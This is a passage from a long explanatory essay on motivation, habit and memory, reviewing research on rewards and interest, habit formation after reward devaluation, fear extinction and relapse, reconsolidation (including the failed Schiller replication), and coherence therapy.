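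Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined the results of 128 similar experiments in a 1999 meta-analysis. Compared with no reward, a reward for taking part reduced the time people later chose to spend on the activity by 0.40 standard deviations. An effect of this size means that roughly two-thirds of unrewarded people would spend longer on the activity than the average rewarded person. A reward for finishing the task reduced the time by 0.36 standard deviations, and a reward for doing the task well reduced it by 0.28. People's reported interest changed less. Praise increased the time they chose to spend by 0.33 standard deviations.

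Judy Cameron and David Pierce had concluded from a 1994 meta-analysis that rewards do harm only in limited circumstances. They and Deci's group disagreed sharply about how to combine the studies, including how to treat dull tasks. Deci's group left these out of its main analysis because a reward can't undermine an interest that nobody has. Cameron, Pierce and Katherine Banko included them in a 2001 analysis and found that rewards increased the time people later chose to spend on dull tasks. On interesting tasks, they too found a harmful effect when people expected a material reward that depended only loosely on how well they did.

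The dull tasks matter for Mill's account because people often start out indifferent to a means that later becomes an end. The reluctant mother, for example, didn't start out enjoying motherhood as Deci's students enjoyed puzzles. The evidence is consistent with reward creating some interest in such activities, though choosing to spend a few more minutes on a task falls far short of loving it for itself. When people already enjoy an activity, payment can make them less willing to do it for free, so the simple story is wrong for those activities.

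Deci and his colleagues explained the different effects of money and praise by arguing that people lose interest in an activity when a reward feels like an attempt to control them, and gain interest when they take it as a sign that they are good at it. This could also explain how a student comes to love a compulsory subject. His growing skill may matter more than his grades, and Allport himself observed that people like to do what they do well.

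### Why it helps to have ends

Mill thought that people are often better off for wanting useful things for their own sake, even though the miser's love of money looks like a mistake. He wrote that life would be poorly supplied with sources of happiness if people never came to want for itself what they first wanted as a means. He also thought people should love virtue for itself, even on occasions when it does no good. Someone who is honest only when honesty benefits them has to work out each time whether it does, and other people can't rely on them to be honest.

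*On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (Frankfurt, 2009) begins with the familiar picture in which a means gets its value from some end outside itself. But an end can also be useful to the person who has it, because it gives her something worthwhile to do. Schmidtz quotes Frankfurt's comparison between a life devoted to a great benefit that requires only pressing a button and a life devoted to a lesser end that requires complex and varied activity. Frankfurt thought the second life more meaningful, so the value of an end to the person who has it depends partly on what she must do to reach it.

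In his lectures *Taking Ourselves Seriously* (2005), Frankfurt imagines someone who wants each thing only for the sake of another. She would be busy but could never feel that she had achieved anything. He believed that love supplies the ends people need, and that nobody can start or stop loving simply by deciding to.

The philosopher Richard Moran (2007), in *Review Essay on The Reasons of Love*, doubts parts of this argument. Parents and musicians never finish what they are doing, but they don't find it empty for that reason. People can also want something for itself without being very committed to it, as when they play tennis half-heartedly for its own sake. He also questions whether anyone could pursue only means, since even a dull job done for the rent must eventually lead to something the person values in itself. If he is right, nearly everyone already has some ends, and the usefulness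 of having ends is no reason to protect any particular one.

*The Paradox of the End* takes the idea to an extreme, arguing that an end is valuable only for the direction it gives to people's efforts, as long as they believe it is important. If so, people convinced by the argument would risk losing that direction, because they would stop believing that their ends were important.

Schmidtz avoids this problem by separating a person's reasons for choosing an end from her reasons for pursuing it. His example is Kate, a teenager who has no idea what to do with her life but badly wants a career, and decides to become a surgeon. Schmidtz calls her wish to settle on a career a *maieutic* end, from the Greek for midwifery, because she achieves it by acquiring other ends. Once she has settled on surgery, she has achieved that end, so it isn't her reason for operating on people, and she can now care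 about surgery for itself.

By contrast, if Kate had become a surgeon only for the prestige, she would have no reason to continue once she stopped caring about prestige. Schmidtz also mentions someone who might be healthier if she ate broccoli for the taste instead of for her health. Cultivating the taste makes sense only while she still wants to be healthy. Kate's reason for choosing a career, however, can disappear without making the career pointless.

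One could object that Kate still has a broader goal, to have something to live for, and that surgery and marriage are both means to it. In Schmidtz's reply, Kate's husband dies in a car accident. If he had been only her means of having someone to live for, she should now give up her devotion to him and look for a replacement, since there are "lots of fish in the sea", but she can't. His death is in effect a devaluation test. Her devotion continues although it no longer serves the supposed purpose, and she refuses a substitute, at least for a long time.

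### A friendship and a career

If some commitments help people only when held as ends, then treating every commitment as a strategy open to revision could destroy the benefits of some of them. A lonely man might join a choir to meet people and become close to Ann, another singer. Their friendship relieves his loneliness partly because they care about each other in particular. If he treated it as a strategy, he would keep asking whether someone else might relieve his loneliness better, and he would drop Ann if she fell ill and became poor company. Once she noticed his attitude, she would trust him less, and he would lose the closeness he had joined the choir to find.

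But he can recognize that loneliness led him to Ann and still visit her in hospital for her sake. He can also be willing to end the friendship if she becomes cruel without treating her as a means, just as a mother can be willing to call the police on a violent son without treating him as one. Constantly comparing Ann with other possible friends would damage the friendship, but he can know how it began without doing that.

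Someone who believes that commitments are strategies might reply that the man's affection for Ann is itself a strategy, because he needed company and real affection is what works. This may be a good explanation of how he came to care about her. We could test whether it still explains why he cares by seeing what happens if he marries happily and is no longer lonely. If he then loses interest in Ann, the friendship was a means. If he keeps visiting her, the strategy explains only how his affection began.

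Frankfurt's view that people can't stop loving at will suggests that a strong friendship would survive such an explanation. He says in his lectures that his close friends are especially important to him because he cares about them, and that they would matter no more than anyone else if he didn't. He couldn't withdraw that judgement on learning that he had first sought them out for company. A new friendship may be more fragile. If the man had started to wonder in his second week at the choir whether Ann was the best use of his evenings, he might never have grown fond of her.

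A career is easier to treat as a means than a relationship is. Ann would be hurt to learn that the man saw her only to avoid being lonely, but Kate's patients mostly need her to operate well, and a surgeon who works for money or prestige may do that too. Kate would probably get less out of her career if she treated it that way, though. Schmidtz thinks her career gives her so much to live for partly because her commitment to it no longer depends on what she gets from it.

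Careers also change in ways that give people reason to reconsider them. Schmidtz describes a chess grandmaster whose devotion to the game has left him less and less able to care about anything else. He is completely satisfied, but he might have had more to live for if he had chosen differently. If he ever tires of chess, he will have nothing, even though he loved it for its own sake. Someone with other ends can give up a line of work more easily, as Ruby did with data science.

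It is harder to say how often someone should review her career. Schmidtz points out that people often have to choose a career without a decisive reason, hoping to grow into it. Someone who reconsiders her choice every month may never grow into it, and will then find at every review that the work means little to her.

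## Habits that continue after the reward has lost its value

Kate can review her career because she knows what she gets out of it. The Friday saver doesn't think about what his transfers are for, so he can easily keep making them after they stop serving their purpose. Allport had mentioned rats that kept up a learned routine after they were full, but a full animal may still find food attractive. In the early 1980s Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson, psychologists at Cambridge, ran a stricter test in which they made the food repulsive.

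### The experiment with rats

A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. Researchers then take it away from the lever, let it eat some pellets and inject it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. After several pairings, the rat avoids the pellets. Finally, they return it to the lever, which no longer delivers anything, and count how often it presses.

If pellets still came during the test, even a rat pressing out of habit would find them disgusting and soon learn to stop. Without pellets, a rat can hold back only by combining two things it learned separately, that the lever brings pellets and that pellets are now disgusting. Every rat presses less once pressing earns nothing, so the researchers also need comparison rats that had the pellets and the illness at different times and still like the food.

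Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), found that rats trained to press a lever for food pellets pressed less once they had come to dislike the pellets, so they had been pressing as a means of getting food. Adams then varied the amount of practice in *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation* (1982). Rats trained with 100 rewarded presses still pressed less once they disliked the pellets, but rats trained with 500 pressed about as often as rats that still liked them. The extra practice seemed to have turned pressing from a means of getting food into a habit.

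### Five failures with people

For years only one experiment showed the same change in people. In *A Specific Role for Posterior Dorsolateral Striatum in Human Habit Learning*, Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009) had 31 volunteers press keys for two snacks, some for one day and others for three. The volunteers then ate one of the snacks until they no longer found it pleasant. Those with one day's practice then pressed less for that snack, while those with three days' practice kept pressing.

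*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five attempts between 2011 and 2016 to produce habits through extra practice. The last two closely copied Tricomi's procedure.

| Task | People | Amounts of practice compared | How one result lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock to the wrist | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | Researchers disconnected the shock to one wrist |
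| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Researchers removed one earpiece |
| Press a key to win coins in a game | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per picture | Participants learned that some coins now cost them points |
| Press a key for M&Ms or corn chips | 64 | One or three days, averaging 1,897 or 8,642 presses | Participants ate one snack until they wanted no more |
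| Press a key for M&Ms or popcorn | 51 | One or three days, averaging 2,105 or 11,407 presses | Participants ate one snack until they wanted no more |

In all five experiments, people responded less for the outcome that had lost its value, and longer practice did not reliably weaken this adjustment. For example, when a shock or noise could no longer reach them, they cut their responses to its signal by about three-quarters. In the noise experiment, people with 48 practice trials adjusted slightly less well than people with four, but people with 96 did not. In the last three experiments, the data were about four times as likely if extra practice made no difference to the adjustment as if it did.

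The participants may still have formed habits despite these results. In every experiment, some people kept responding for the unwanted result, especially when it was a snack. Three days may also be too short for a habit to grow noticeably stronger. De Wit and colleagues also point out that rats keep adjusting even after long training if they learned with a choice of two responses, as people did in the first three experiments.

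Tricomi's volunteers had also lain in a noisy brain scanner, which might have made it harder for them to think about what they wanted. But when Gera and colleagues repeated the experiment in a scanner in 2023, longer practice still made no difference. Pool and colleagues had already found no effect of longer practice in a study at several laboratories.

De Wit and colleagues also point out that persistence is hard to interpret, because counting presses can't distinguish stronger habits from more trouble overriding them. In an earlier version of the shock experiment, patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept pressing the unnecessary pedal more than healthy people did, but only after extra practice. The patients may have been prone to forming strong habits, or both groups may have formed equally strong habits that the patients had more trouble overriding.

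In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) changed the link between the action and the reward rather than the reward's value. Students saw a shape on a screen and could press a key once a second. During training, pressing brought coins 60% of the time and waiting brought nothing. In the test, pressing still brought coins 60% of the time, but waiting brought them 90% of the time, so anyone who wanted coins should have stopped pressing.

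In the first experiment, 50 students trained over three days, with 24 two-minute blocks for one shape and six for another. When the rules changed, they went from pressing on 90% of opportunities to 38% for the heavily practised shape, and from 88% to 36% for the other. Two further experiments, with 57 and 147 students, also gave no evidence that extra practice made people slower to adapt.

### Goals that look like habits

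Pool's and Gera's teams noticed that most of their participants hardly changed their pressing after eating their fill of a snack, whether they had practised for one day or three. Both teams suggested that the task creates habits within a single day, so further practice would add nothing. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected instead that these participants still wanted the snack, perhaps for later.

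In their game with gold and diamonds, 107 students trained for one day or three. Both groups pressed far less for gold after being told it would now cost them money. A statistical analysis classed 71 students as adjusting strongly and 36 as adjusting weakly, though most of the 36 still adjusted somewhat. The weak adjusters included 24 of the 55 students who trained for one day and 12 of the 52 who trained for three. If practice had been building habits, weak adjustment should have been more common after three days than after one. The researchers think the more experienced students understood the game better.

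The weak adjusters also gave gold higher pleasantness ratings after the announcement but before the test. Across all the students, the further gold had dropped below diamonds in their ratings, the more their pressing changed. The correlation was 0.32, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the older snack data and found similar correlations of 0.20 for Pool's participants and 0.28 for Gera's.

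These correlations are modest, so the ratings explain only a small part of the differences between people. The new experiment had no group that did the old snack procedure, and the change from food to money may have affected the results in other ways. But the sorting method exaggerated the number of apparent habits. Some students who never pressed for gold in the test still counted as weak adjusters, because they had pressed so rarely during training that their score could hardly change.

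Molinero and colleagues found that apparent habits can be plans based on outdated beliefs, like the mistaken saver's. The students who kept pressing when waiting paid better tended to be those who still believed that pressing brought the coins.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also describe an experiment in which smokers who had just smoked as much as they wanted kept responding to cues for cigarettes, knowing they would want to smoke again later. If someone treats this behaviour as a habit and only interrupts the routine, the smoker will find another way to get cigarettes. Interrupting a routine also won't help someone with an outdated belief, because she needs to learn the facts.

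This gives some support to Ruby's advice to look for a goal behind a pattern that seems pointless. But the goals in these experiments were ordinary, such as having a snack for later or earning coins under rules that no longer applied. The researchers could detect them with simple ratings, without looking for their origins in anyone's childhood.

### What people do when they have no time to think

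In the main test of each snack experiment and in the game with gold and diamonds, people could take as long as they liked to decide whether to press. Old responses are much easier to detect when people have to hurry.

Hardwick and colleagues (2019), in *Time-Dependent Competition Between Goal-Directed and Habitual Response Preparation*, taught people which key to press for each of four symbols. Some people practised for one session and others for four days. The researchers then changed the correct key for two of the symbols. The four-day group pressed the old key more often than the one-session group, but only when they had about 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare. Practising for several weeks instead of a few days did not make these errors much more common.

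Luque and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Habit Formation Through Goal-Directed Response Switching*, came closer to the experiments with rats because they did devalue a reward. After three days of practice, people chose correctly when the usual response no longer led to anything worth having. But when they had half a second or less to respond, switching to a new response slowed them more if they had practised the old one heavily. This extra delay disappeared when they had four seconds.

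So practice does form habits in people, but they can usually override them within a second. That would explain why so many experiments without time pressure found no effect of practice. It doesn't explain every failure, because de Wit and colleagues showed each picture in their coin game for only one second and still found none.

One second may have been too long. Choosing an action may also differ from starting one. Du and Haith (2025), in *Dissociable Habits of Response Preparation Versus Response Initiation*, found that people easily form habits about which response to make, but can stay in control of whether to respond at all. Hardwick's participants had to press a different key, while people in the coin game and nearly all the other failed experiments only had to keep still.

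The results in *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (Watson, Gladwin and colleagues, 2022) fit this explanation. Participants had a fraction of a second to decide whether to collect an ice cream from a passing vehicle. They found it harder to avoid collecting an ice cream that used to earn points than one that had never earned any, so the old response interfered. But they did no worse with vehicles they had seen three times as often as others, although they said their responses to those vehicles felt more automatic.

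Grundmann, Arndt and colleagues (2025), in *Studying human habit formation through motor sequence learning*, did find that errors increased with practice. Over two days, thirty-one people pressed keys with four fingers to follow a dot around a screen. Nobody told them until the end that its movements repeated every 12 steps. When the dot skipped a step, they sometimes pressed the key for the missing step anyway, more often as training went on. This is good evidence that movements become automatic, but weaker evidence that people go on pursuing things they no longer want, because nothing in the task had lost its value. The same is true of Hardwick's experiment, where people wanted to press the correct key throughout.

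### Habits in daily life

Three days of pressing keys is very little practice compared with years of Friday transfers. In *How Are Habits Formed* (2010), Lally and colleagues asked 96 volunteers to do something new, such as having a drink or taking a short walk, at the same point every day for 12 weeks. The volunteers regularly rated how automatic it felt. Their ratings usually rose quickly at first and then levelled off. They took 66 days on average to reach 95% of their highest level, but times ranged from 18 to 254 days. The longest times are projections, because the study lasted only 84 days.

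*Time to Form a Habit* (Singh et al., 2024) reviewed 20 studies of health habits and reported that they typically took about two months to form, with individual times from 4 to 335 days. The time depends heavily on the behaviour. *What Can Machine Learning Teach Us About Habit Formation?* (Buyalskaya et al., 2023) used electronic records instead of people's own ratings, and estimated that hospital workers took weeks to form a habit of washing their hands, while people took months to form a habit of going to the gym.

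We can't tell from these figures when a behaviour would survive the loss of its purpose. Watson's participants said their responses became more automatic with practice, but they remained just as able to change those responses. Someone who walks after lunch without having to remind herself may still stop as soon as her doctor tells her to rest.

Many everyday "bad habits" also continue because people enjoy them. Wang and Monterosso (2025), in *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits*, compare a man who absent-mindedly drives to his old office with a smoker on her way to buy cigarettes. The man turns round as soon as he notices, but the smoker knows where she is going and carries on because she wants to smoke. Smokers are also more likely to stay off cigarettes when they are paid a small amount each day to do so, which would be surprising if they smoked purely out of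 habit.

Wang and Monterosso still think habit plays a part. If the smoker has always smoked after meals, an empty plate makes her think of a cigarette first, and often she considers nothing else. Wood distinguishes habits from temptations more sharply. But if Wang and Monterosso are right, a smoker who no longer thinks of cigarettes automatically will still have to deal with the pleasure of smoking.

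### A trial of ways to stop snacking

*Habit degradation strategies promote faster early reductions in unhealthy snacking habit strength* (Edgren, Baretta and Inauen, 2026) tested several ways of breaking a habit on 313 adults who wanted to eat fewer unhealthy snacks at home. Each person picked a situation that usually led to snacking, such as an afternoon coffee break. The researchers randomly assigned most of them to write a plan using one of three strategies: doing something else instead, such as eating fruit; resisting, for instance by talking themselves out of it; or keeping snacks out of reach.

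Half the people using each strategy also received encouraging messages, points and an animated trophy in an app whenever they reported resisting. A control group of 50 made no plan, and the researchers asked them not to try to break the habit. Every evening for the next 12 weeks, participants rated how automatic their snacking was in the chosen situation, from 0 to 4.

The plans helped for about a week. In the first week, ratings fell by an average of 0.07 points a day among people with a plan and 0.03 among those without one, for total drops of about half a point and a fifth of a point. Having a plan accounted for about 3% of the variation between people in how fast their ratings fell. In the second week, the daily figures were 0.03 and 0.02, too close to be reliable evidence of a difference.

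By the end of the trial, the average rating across all participants had fallen from 2.63 to 1.53. Adjusted for starting ratings, the average was 1.49 for people with a plan and 1.72 for people without one. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, and the data ruled out a benefit as large as half a point. The researchers found no reliable difference between the three strategies, or between people with and without the app's rewards.

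The comparison between strategies was weak, however, because many people didn't follow the one they were assigned. About a third of the written plans described a different strategy, and many people mixed several. On average, participants recorded fewer than nine encounters with their chosen situation in 12 weeks, so the app could rarely reward them.

The control group may have improved because they wanted to snack less and rating their snacking every evening helped them do so. The trial also accepted only people whose first ratings were above the middle of the scale. Some of them had probably given those ratings at an unusually bad time, and their ratings would have fallen anyway.

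### Overriding a habit and losing it

The strongest evidence in these studies is for overriding a habit. Hardwick's participants pressed the new key correctly when they had time, but when they were rushed, a well-practised old response came back without further reward or practice. They had suppressed the old response, at least for the length of the experiment.

A change of surroundings can also stop a behaviour without removing the habit. De Wit and colleagues mention that the cinema regulars who ate stale popcorn at a film did not do so in a meeting room. The meeting room lacked the cinema's cues, so they might still eat stale popcorn at the next film.

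Edgren and colleagues started from the theory that substituting another action should change the habit itself. If someone who usually has a biscuit on her coffee break drinks water instead each time, the break may come to prompt her to drink water. Throwing the biscuits away or resisting them would only stop her from eating them, and leave the link between coffee and biscuits unchanged. People assigned to substitution had the lowest average ratings at the end when they also received rewards, but the differences between strategies were small enough to be due to chance.

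Even a clear advantage for substitution would not have shown whether anyone had lost the habit. A person with no biscuits in the house may say that she no longer eats them automatically because she no longer eats them at all. The ratings of 66 people clearly levelled off during the trial, after 22 days on average, but a steady low rating could mean either that the habit had gone or that it no longer had a chance to appear.

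To find out whether the habit had been removed, the researchers could put the biscuits back on the table during a coffee break, ask the participants to drop their plans, and keep them busy with a difficult conversation. In Hardwick's task, they could have people practise the new keys for months and then test them again at 400 milliseconds. If the old errors had disappeared, and the old key presses took as long to relearn as they had taken to learn the first time, that would be good evidence that the habit had been removed.

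## Whether psychotherapy erases an emotional pattern or overrides it

Psychologists who study fear have run this kind of check for decades. They teach an animal to fear something, wait until it stops reacting, and then see what brings the fear back.

In a typical experiment, a researcher plays a tone and then gives a rat a brief shock. After several pairings, the rat freezes whenever it hears the tone. The researcher then plays the tone repeatedly without the shock until the rat ignores it. This is called extinction. Exposure therapy works in much the same way, so someone who is afraid of dogs spends time near friendly ones until the fear subsides.

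An influential theory that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972 implies that extinction is removal. In a simple version, the rat's expectation of a shock is a number V between 0 and 1. After each tone, V moves a fixed fraction of the way towards what actually happened:

new V = V + a(λ − V)

Here λ is 1 if the shock came and 0 if it didn't, and a is the speed of learning. If a is 0.25 and V starts at 0.8, V falls to 0.6 after one tone without a shock, 0.45 after two and about 0.01 after fifteen. By then, according to the theory, this rat is almost the same as one that has never had a shock. As *The computational nature of memory modification* explains, researchers now widely reject this part of the theory, because extinguished fears come back.

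### How a fear returns

Bouton's *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning* (2002) describes how fear of a tone once paired with a shock can return even if the two never occur together again. Sometimes the passage of time is enough. In Bouton's laboratory, the first tone after a delay could provoke as strong a response as it had at the end of the original training.

A change of place can also bring the fear back. In one experiment, rats learned to fear a signal in one box and then were exposed to it 84 times without a shock in another. Their fear disappeared after about 20 of these trials but returned when they went back to the first box. Other researchers saw the same thing after more than 160 trials. Bouton also describes rats that had learned to press a lever for a mixture of heroin and cocaine. After 20 sessions without the drug in a different box, they pressed the lever in the original box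 about as often as they had when the drug first stopped.

The third cause is new shocks. If the rat gets a few without the tone, the tone frightens it again the next day. In Bouton's experiments, this happened only when the rat got the shocks in the same place where it later heard the tone.

Some of these returns of fear may not be relapses, since a rat has some reason to be afraid if it has just had a shock or is back in the box where it used to get them. But the fear also returns, though less strongly, in a third box where nothing bad has ever happened. Fresh shocks are also far less likely to increase a rat's fear of a signal that never went through extinction, so they aren't just making the rat more nervous about everything. These results are hard to explain unless the original learning survived.

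Bouton compares the tone after extinction to the word "Fire!", which means one thing in a cinema and another in a shooting gallery. The tone can mean either danger or safety. The safe meaning depends more on the setting than the dangerous one does, so fear tends to return when the place changes or time passes. Presenting a small cue from the extinction sessions just before the test reduces this return of fear, which supports his account.

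Extinction may still weaken some of the original learning. *Molecular Mechanisms of Reconsolidation-Dependent Memory Updating* points out that fear usually returns only in part, and that extinction seems to weaken some of the brain connections that support it.

The speed of relearning is an imperfect clue to whether the original learning survived. Rabbits relearned an extinguished eye-blink faster than they would have learned a new one, as one would expect if the old learning had survived. But after many extinction trials, rats can be slower to relearn a fear than they were to learn it, even when other tests show that the original learning is still there. Bouton thinks the rats still remember that the signal was safe. So if someone is slow to relearn an old habit or fear, that doesn't prove that therapy removed it.

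People show similar effects. *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* (Anderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covered 242 studies in which researchers tested whether fear had returned after a delay. Patients with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) differed fairly consistently from healthy people, while results for anxious people were mixed. The delay was only about a day in most of the studies, and many used shocks paired with pictures of coloured lamps or shapes, so the results may not apply to a phobia that has lasted twenty years.

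### Exposure therapy after the discovery of relapse

If exposure leaves the old fear in place, therapists can try to make the new learning stronger and easier to remember. Craske, Treanor and colleagues (2014), in *Maximizing exposure therapy*, call this an inhibitory learning approach. The therapist helps the patient test what he fears will happen, rather than simply waiting for him to calm down. Someone who believes that a racing heart will make him collapse might predict exactly when he will collapse, then run upstairs to see whether he does. He would practise in several places, so that the lesson isn't tied to the clinic, and without the pills or companion that make him feel safe.

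Another technique is to let the feared outcome happen occasionally. Bouton's group tried something similar with animals that had learned to expect food after a signal. During extinction, food still followed the signal one time in eight. The animals responded more than after ordinary extinction, but returned to their old behaviour more slowly when regular food resumed. Similarly, a shy person who risks an occasional rebuff during therapy may be less likely to take the next one as proof that she was right to be afraid.

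Trials of these techniques have had mixed results. *Examination of the Benefits of Inhibitory Retrieval Strategies and Associated Mechanisms*, a dissertation from Vanderbilt University, found that they helped in exposure treatment, and that occasional bad outcomes reduced the return of fearful behaviour a week later. *Great expectations*, a dissertation from Leiden, found that exposure reduced PTSD symptoms but that adding these techniques did not make it more effective. According to *Maximizing expectancy violation and exposure outcomes in patients with PTSD*, about 30% of PTSD patients still have clinical-level symptoms after exposure therapy.

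It is also unclear how much patients need to be surprised. *How Do Patients' Fear Prediction and Fear Experience Impact Exposure-Based Therapy* followed 268 people with panic disorder and agoraphobia. They tended to expect more fear than they felt, and the gap stayed about the same throughout treatment. The patients who improved most were those whose expected fear fell the most, and the researchers concluded that patients can get better without finding that they had overestimated their fear. But the study measured only how afraid patients expected to be, which is different from whether they expected to collapse.

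### Reopening a memory

None of these techniques is meant to remove the old fear. A rat experiment reported in *Fear memories require protein synthesis in the amygdala for reconsolidation after retrieval* (Nader, Schafe and LeDoux, 2000) raised the possibility of removing it. The experiment built on the finding that a new memory becomes stable only after brain cells make new proteins. The drug anisomycin blocks protein production, and injecting it into the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, soon after training prevents a fear memory from lasting.

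Nader and his colleagues waited until the memory was stable, either one day or 14 days after training, then reactivated it and injected the drug shortly afterwards. In later tests, the rats behaved as if they had lost the memory. Rats given the drug without a reminder, or six hours after one, kept their fear. Apparently the reminder made the memory unstable for a few hours, and the rats had to store it again, a process called *reconsolidation*.

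The rats may have lost the memory or only the ability to retrieve it. Schroyens, Beckers and Luyten (2022), in *Appraising reconsolidation theory and its empirical validation*, point out that researchers usually can't tell which from behaviour. Perhaps the drug changes how the animal feels, and it can't recall the memory later because it no longer feels as it did on the drug.

Anisomycin isn't safe for people. In 2009 Marie Monfils and colleagues did without it by giving rats a single reminder and then ordinary extinction while the memory was supposedly still unstable. The rats' fear didn't return with time, in a new place or after fresh shocks.

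*Preventing the return of fear in humans using reconsolidation update mechanisms* (Schiller, Monfils and colleagues, 2010) reported the same effect in people. On the first day, 65 people saw two coloured squares, one of which came with a mild shock to the wrist 38% of the time. The researchers measured fear by how much more people sweated at that square than at the other. On the second day, everyone went through extinction. Twenty people saw the shock square once as a reminder ten minutes beforehand, 23 saw it six hours beforehand, and 22 had no reminder.

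On the third day, fear had returned in the six-hour group and the group without a reminder, but not in the ten-minute group. About a year later, the researchers gave 19 participants four shocks and tested them again. Fear came back in the other two groups but not in the eight people from the ten-minute group. In a second experiment with 18 people, the researchers paired two squares with shocks and gave a reminder of only one, and fear returned only for the square without a reminder.

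### The failed replication

This seemed to show that a single reminder and a short wait could turn suppression into removal. The idea attracted great interest as a possible treatment for trauma. Chalkia, Schroyens and colleagues (2020), in *No persistent attenuation of fear memories in humans*, set out to repeat the main comparison with 62 people in each group. They registered their plan with a journal in advance so that the journal would publish the study whatever the result.

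Schiller's team had reported excluding about 8% of participants because they had not learned the fear or had not lost it. But when Chalkia's team applied the published rules to its first 35 participants, it would have had to exclude about three-quarters of them. *The three R's of scientific integrity* (McIntosh and Chambers, 2020) reports that Schiller then acknowledged that the original team had excluded about half of everyone who enrolled, many of them on "a judgment call" after the first or second day. The team shared its data and published a correction in 2018, but could not state rules that fully matched its choices.

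Chalkia's team used an approximate version of those rules and tested 246 people to get the 124 they needed. Fear returned in both groups. At the end of extinction, the average difference in sweating between the squares was 0.01 on their scale, so people had practically stopped distinguishing them. A day later it was 0.22 in the reminder group and 0.17 in the group without a reminder. Four more shocks also brought the fear back equally in both groups.

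Chalkia, Van Oudenhove and Beckers (2020) then reanalysed the original data. They could mostly reproduce the first experiment's results by leaving out exactly the people Schiller's team had left out. Under every consistent exclusion rule they tried, the reminder made no difference. They couldn't confirm the second experiment's result even with the original participants. McIntosh and Chambers, who edited the journal that published both papers, concluded that the 2010 study should no longer count as evidence, but added that other studies shouldn't be judged by its faults.

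Those other studies have had mixed results. Chalkia's team cites a 2016 meta-analysis by Kredlow, Unger and Otto, which found a small to moderate benefit of the reminder in people and no significant benefit for fear in other animals. Larger effects tended to come from smaller studies, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. *Reactivation-Dependent Amnesia for Contextual Fear Memories* (Schroyens, Sigwald and colleagues, 2020) found evidence of such publication bias in research on memory loss after reactivation.

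### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments have not settled the matter. *Dissociable memory modulation mechanisms facilitate fear amnesia at different timescales*, from December 2025, reports three experiments with 57, 79 and 75 people in which a reminder before extinction prevented the return of fear. But the benefit soon after extinction depended on an intact prefrontal cortex, an area involved in self-control, and unlike the later benefit, it was not tied to a particular cue. The researchers suspect that the two effects have different causes. At least the early one could be a form of suppression.

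Drug studies have also had mixed results. Propranolol, a common heart drug, is safe enough to give people after a reminder of what they fear. *Re-encountering the phobic cue within days after a reconsolidation intervention is crucial*, a 2025 trial with 69 people who feared spiders, found a lasting reduction in fear only when people met a spider again within days of the treatment. If the drug had erased the fear, they should not have needed the second meeting. Perhaps people had to discover that they were calmer before they stopped expecting to panic, or perhaps the meeting worked as ordinary exposure.

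*The Use of Behavioral Reconsolidation Interference in Depressive Disorders* (Forster, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) tested the reminder on something closer to depression. Sixty people first failed at word puzzles, most of which had time limits that were too short. The next day they did arithmetic. One group succeeded from the start, another failed briefly as a reminder before succeeding, and the last kept failing. On the third day they all tried the word puzzles again, and the groups showed no robust differences. This is weak evidence against the reminder, because even a full session of success gave no clear advantage over continued failure, so there was little benefit for a reminder to prolong.

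The outlook is somewhat better for cravings. *Renewal and reacquisition of substance-associated relapse*, a 2026 review, describes findings that people smoked less for up to a month after a reminder followed by extinction. But many people who quit smoking relapse later than that.

### Richard and his colleague's good idea

The founders of coherence therapy, Ecker and his co-authors, make a larger claim, about beliefs people have held since childhood. *The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy* describes their assumption that a person with a symptom such as Richard's self-doubt has an unspoken "emotional truth" that makes the symptom necessary, so they don't regard it as a malfunction. The therapist therefore helps the person feel this belief and put it into words, rather than arguing with the symptom, and then looks for an experience that contradicts the belief.

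After Richard put into words his fear that people would hate him for speaking confidently, he took the sentence home on a card and reread it. Then, at a meeting, he thought of a solution but kept it to himself. A moment later a colleague confidently proposed the same solution, and everyone was happy with it.

At the next session the therapist had Richard relive this scene several times while he also felt the old certainty that confidence makes people hateful. Ecker and his co-authors report that the self-doubt then lost its force. Richard must have seen likeable, confident people many times before, but Ecker's group believes those occasions hadn't helped because the old belief wasn't active at the time.

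The case fits their theory but also fits others. Richard had watched someone take the risk he was avoiding and come to no harm, which can reduce a fear without any special timing. He also had a sympathetic listener and a reason to try speaking up. Bouton's work suggests that the therapist could test further by seeing Richard a year later, in a new job or after a week at his father's house, to find out whether the dread had come back.

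### What coherence therapy would have to show

The founders claim that the procedure helps people, that it works through reconsolidation and that the change is permanent. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a therapy could help people through some other mechanism, or work through reconsolidation without producing permanent change.

The evidence that the procedure helps is mainly case reports like Richard's. They show that some people improved during the therapy, but therapists choose which cases to write up, and nobody knows how those patients would have done with a different therapist. The drug trials that Schroyens and colleagues reviewed are better controlled, but they tested a different procedure. Some found that a reminder followed by a drug such as propranolol relieved phobias or PTSD, and others found no effect. One found that patients' bodies reacted less when they imagined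 the trauma, but their symptoms did not improve.

Showing that a therapy works through reconsolidation is harder. At a minimum, researchers should find that the reminder and the new experience work only together, that the new experience fails if it comes many hours after the reminder, and that only the reactivated memory changes. Schroyens and colleagues cite one review in which none of 168 human studies met all the proposed criteria, and another in which only two of 91 tested all of them. For coherence therapy, a trial could present the contradictory scene to half the patients while they feel the old belief, and to the other half a day later, when they don't feel it. If both groups improved equally, reconsolidation would be a poor explanation.

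Ecker's reply to the failed laboratory studies is that a reminder alone doesn't make a memory unstable, and that something must also contradict what the person expects. Ecker (2014) complained that Schiller, Nader and others were promoting an outdated account of how reconsolidation works. Many researchers now agree that some surprise is necessary. But as with hidden goals, the theory's defenders would have to specify the right surprise in advance, or they could explain away every failure.

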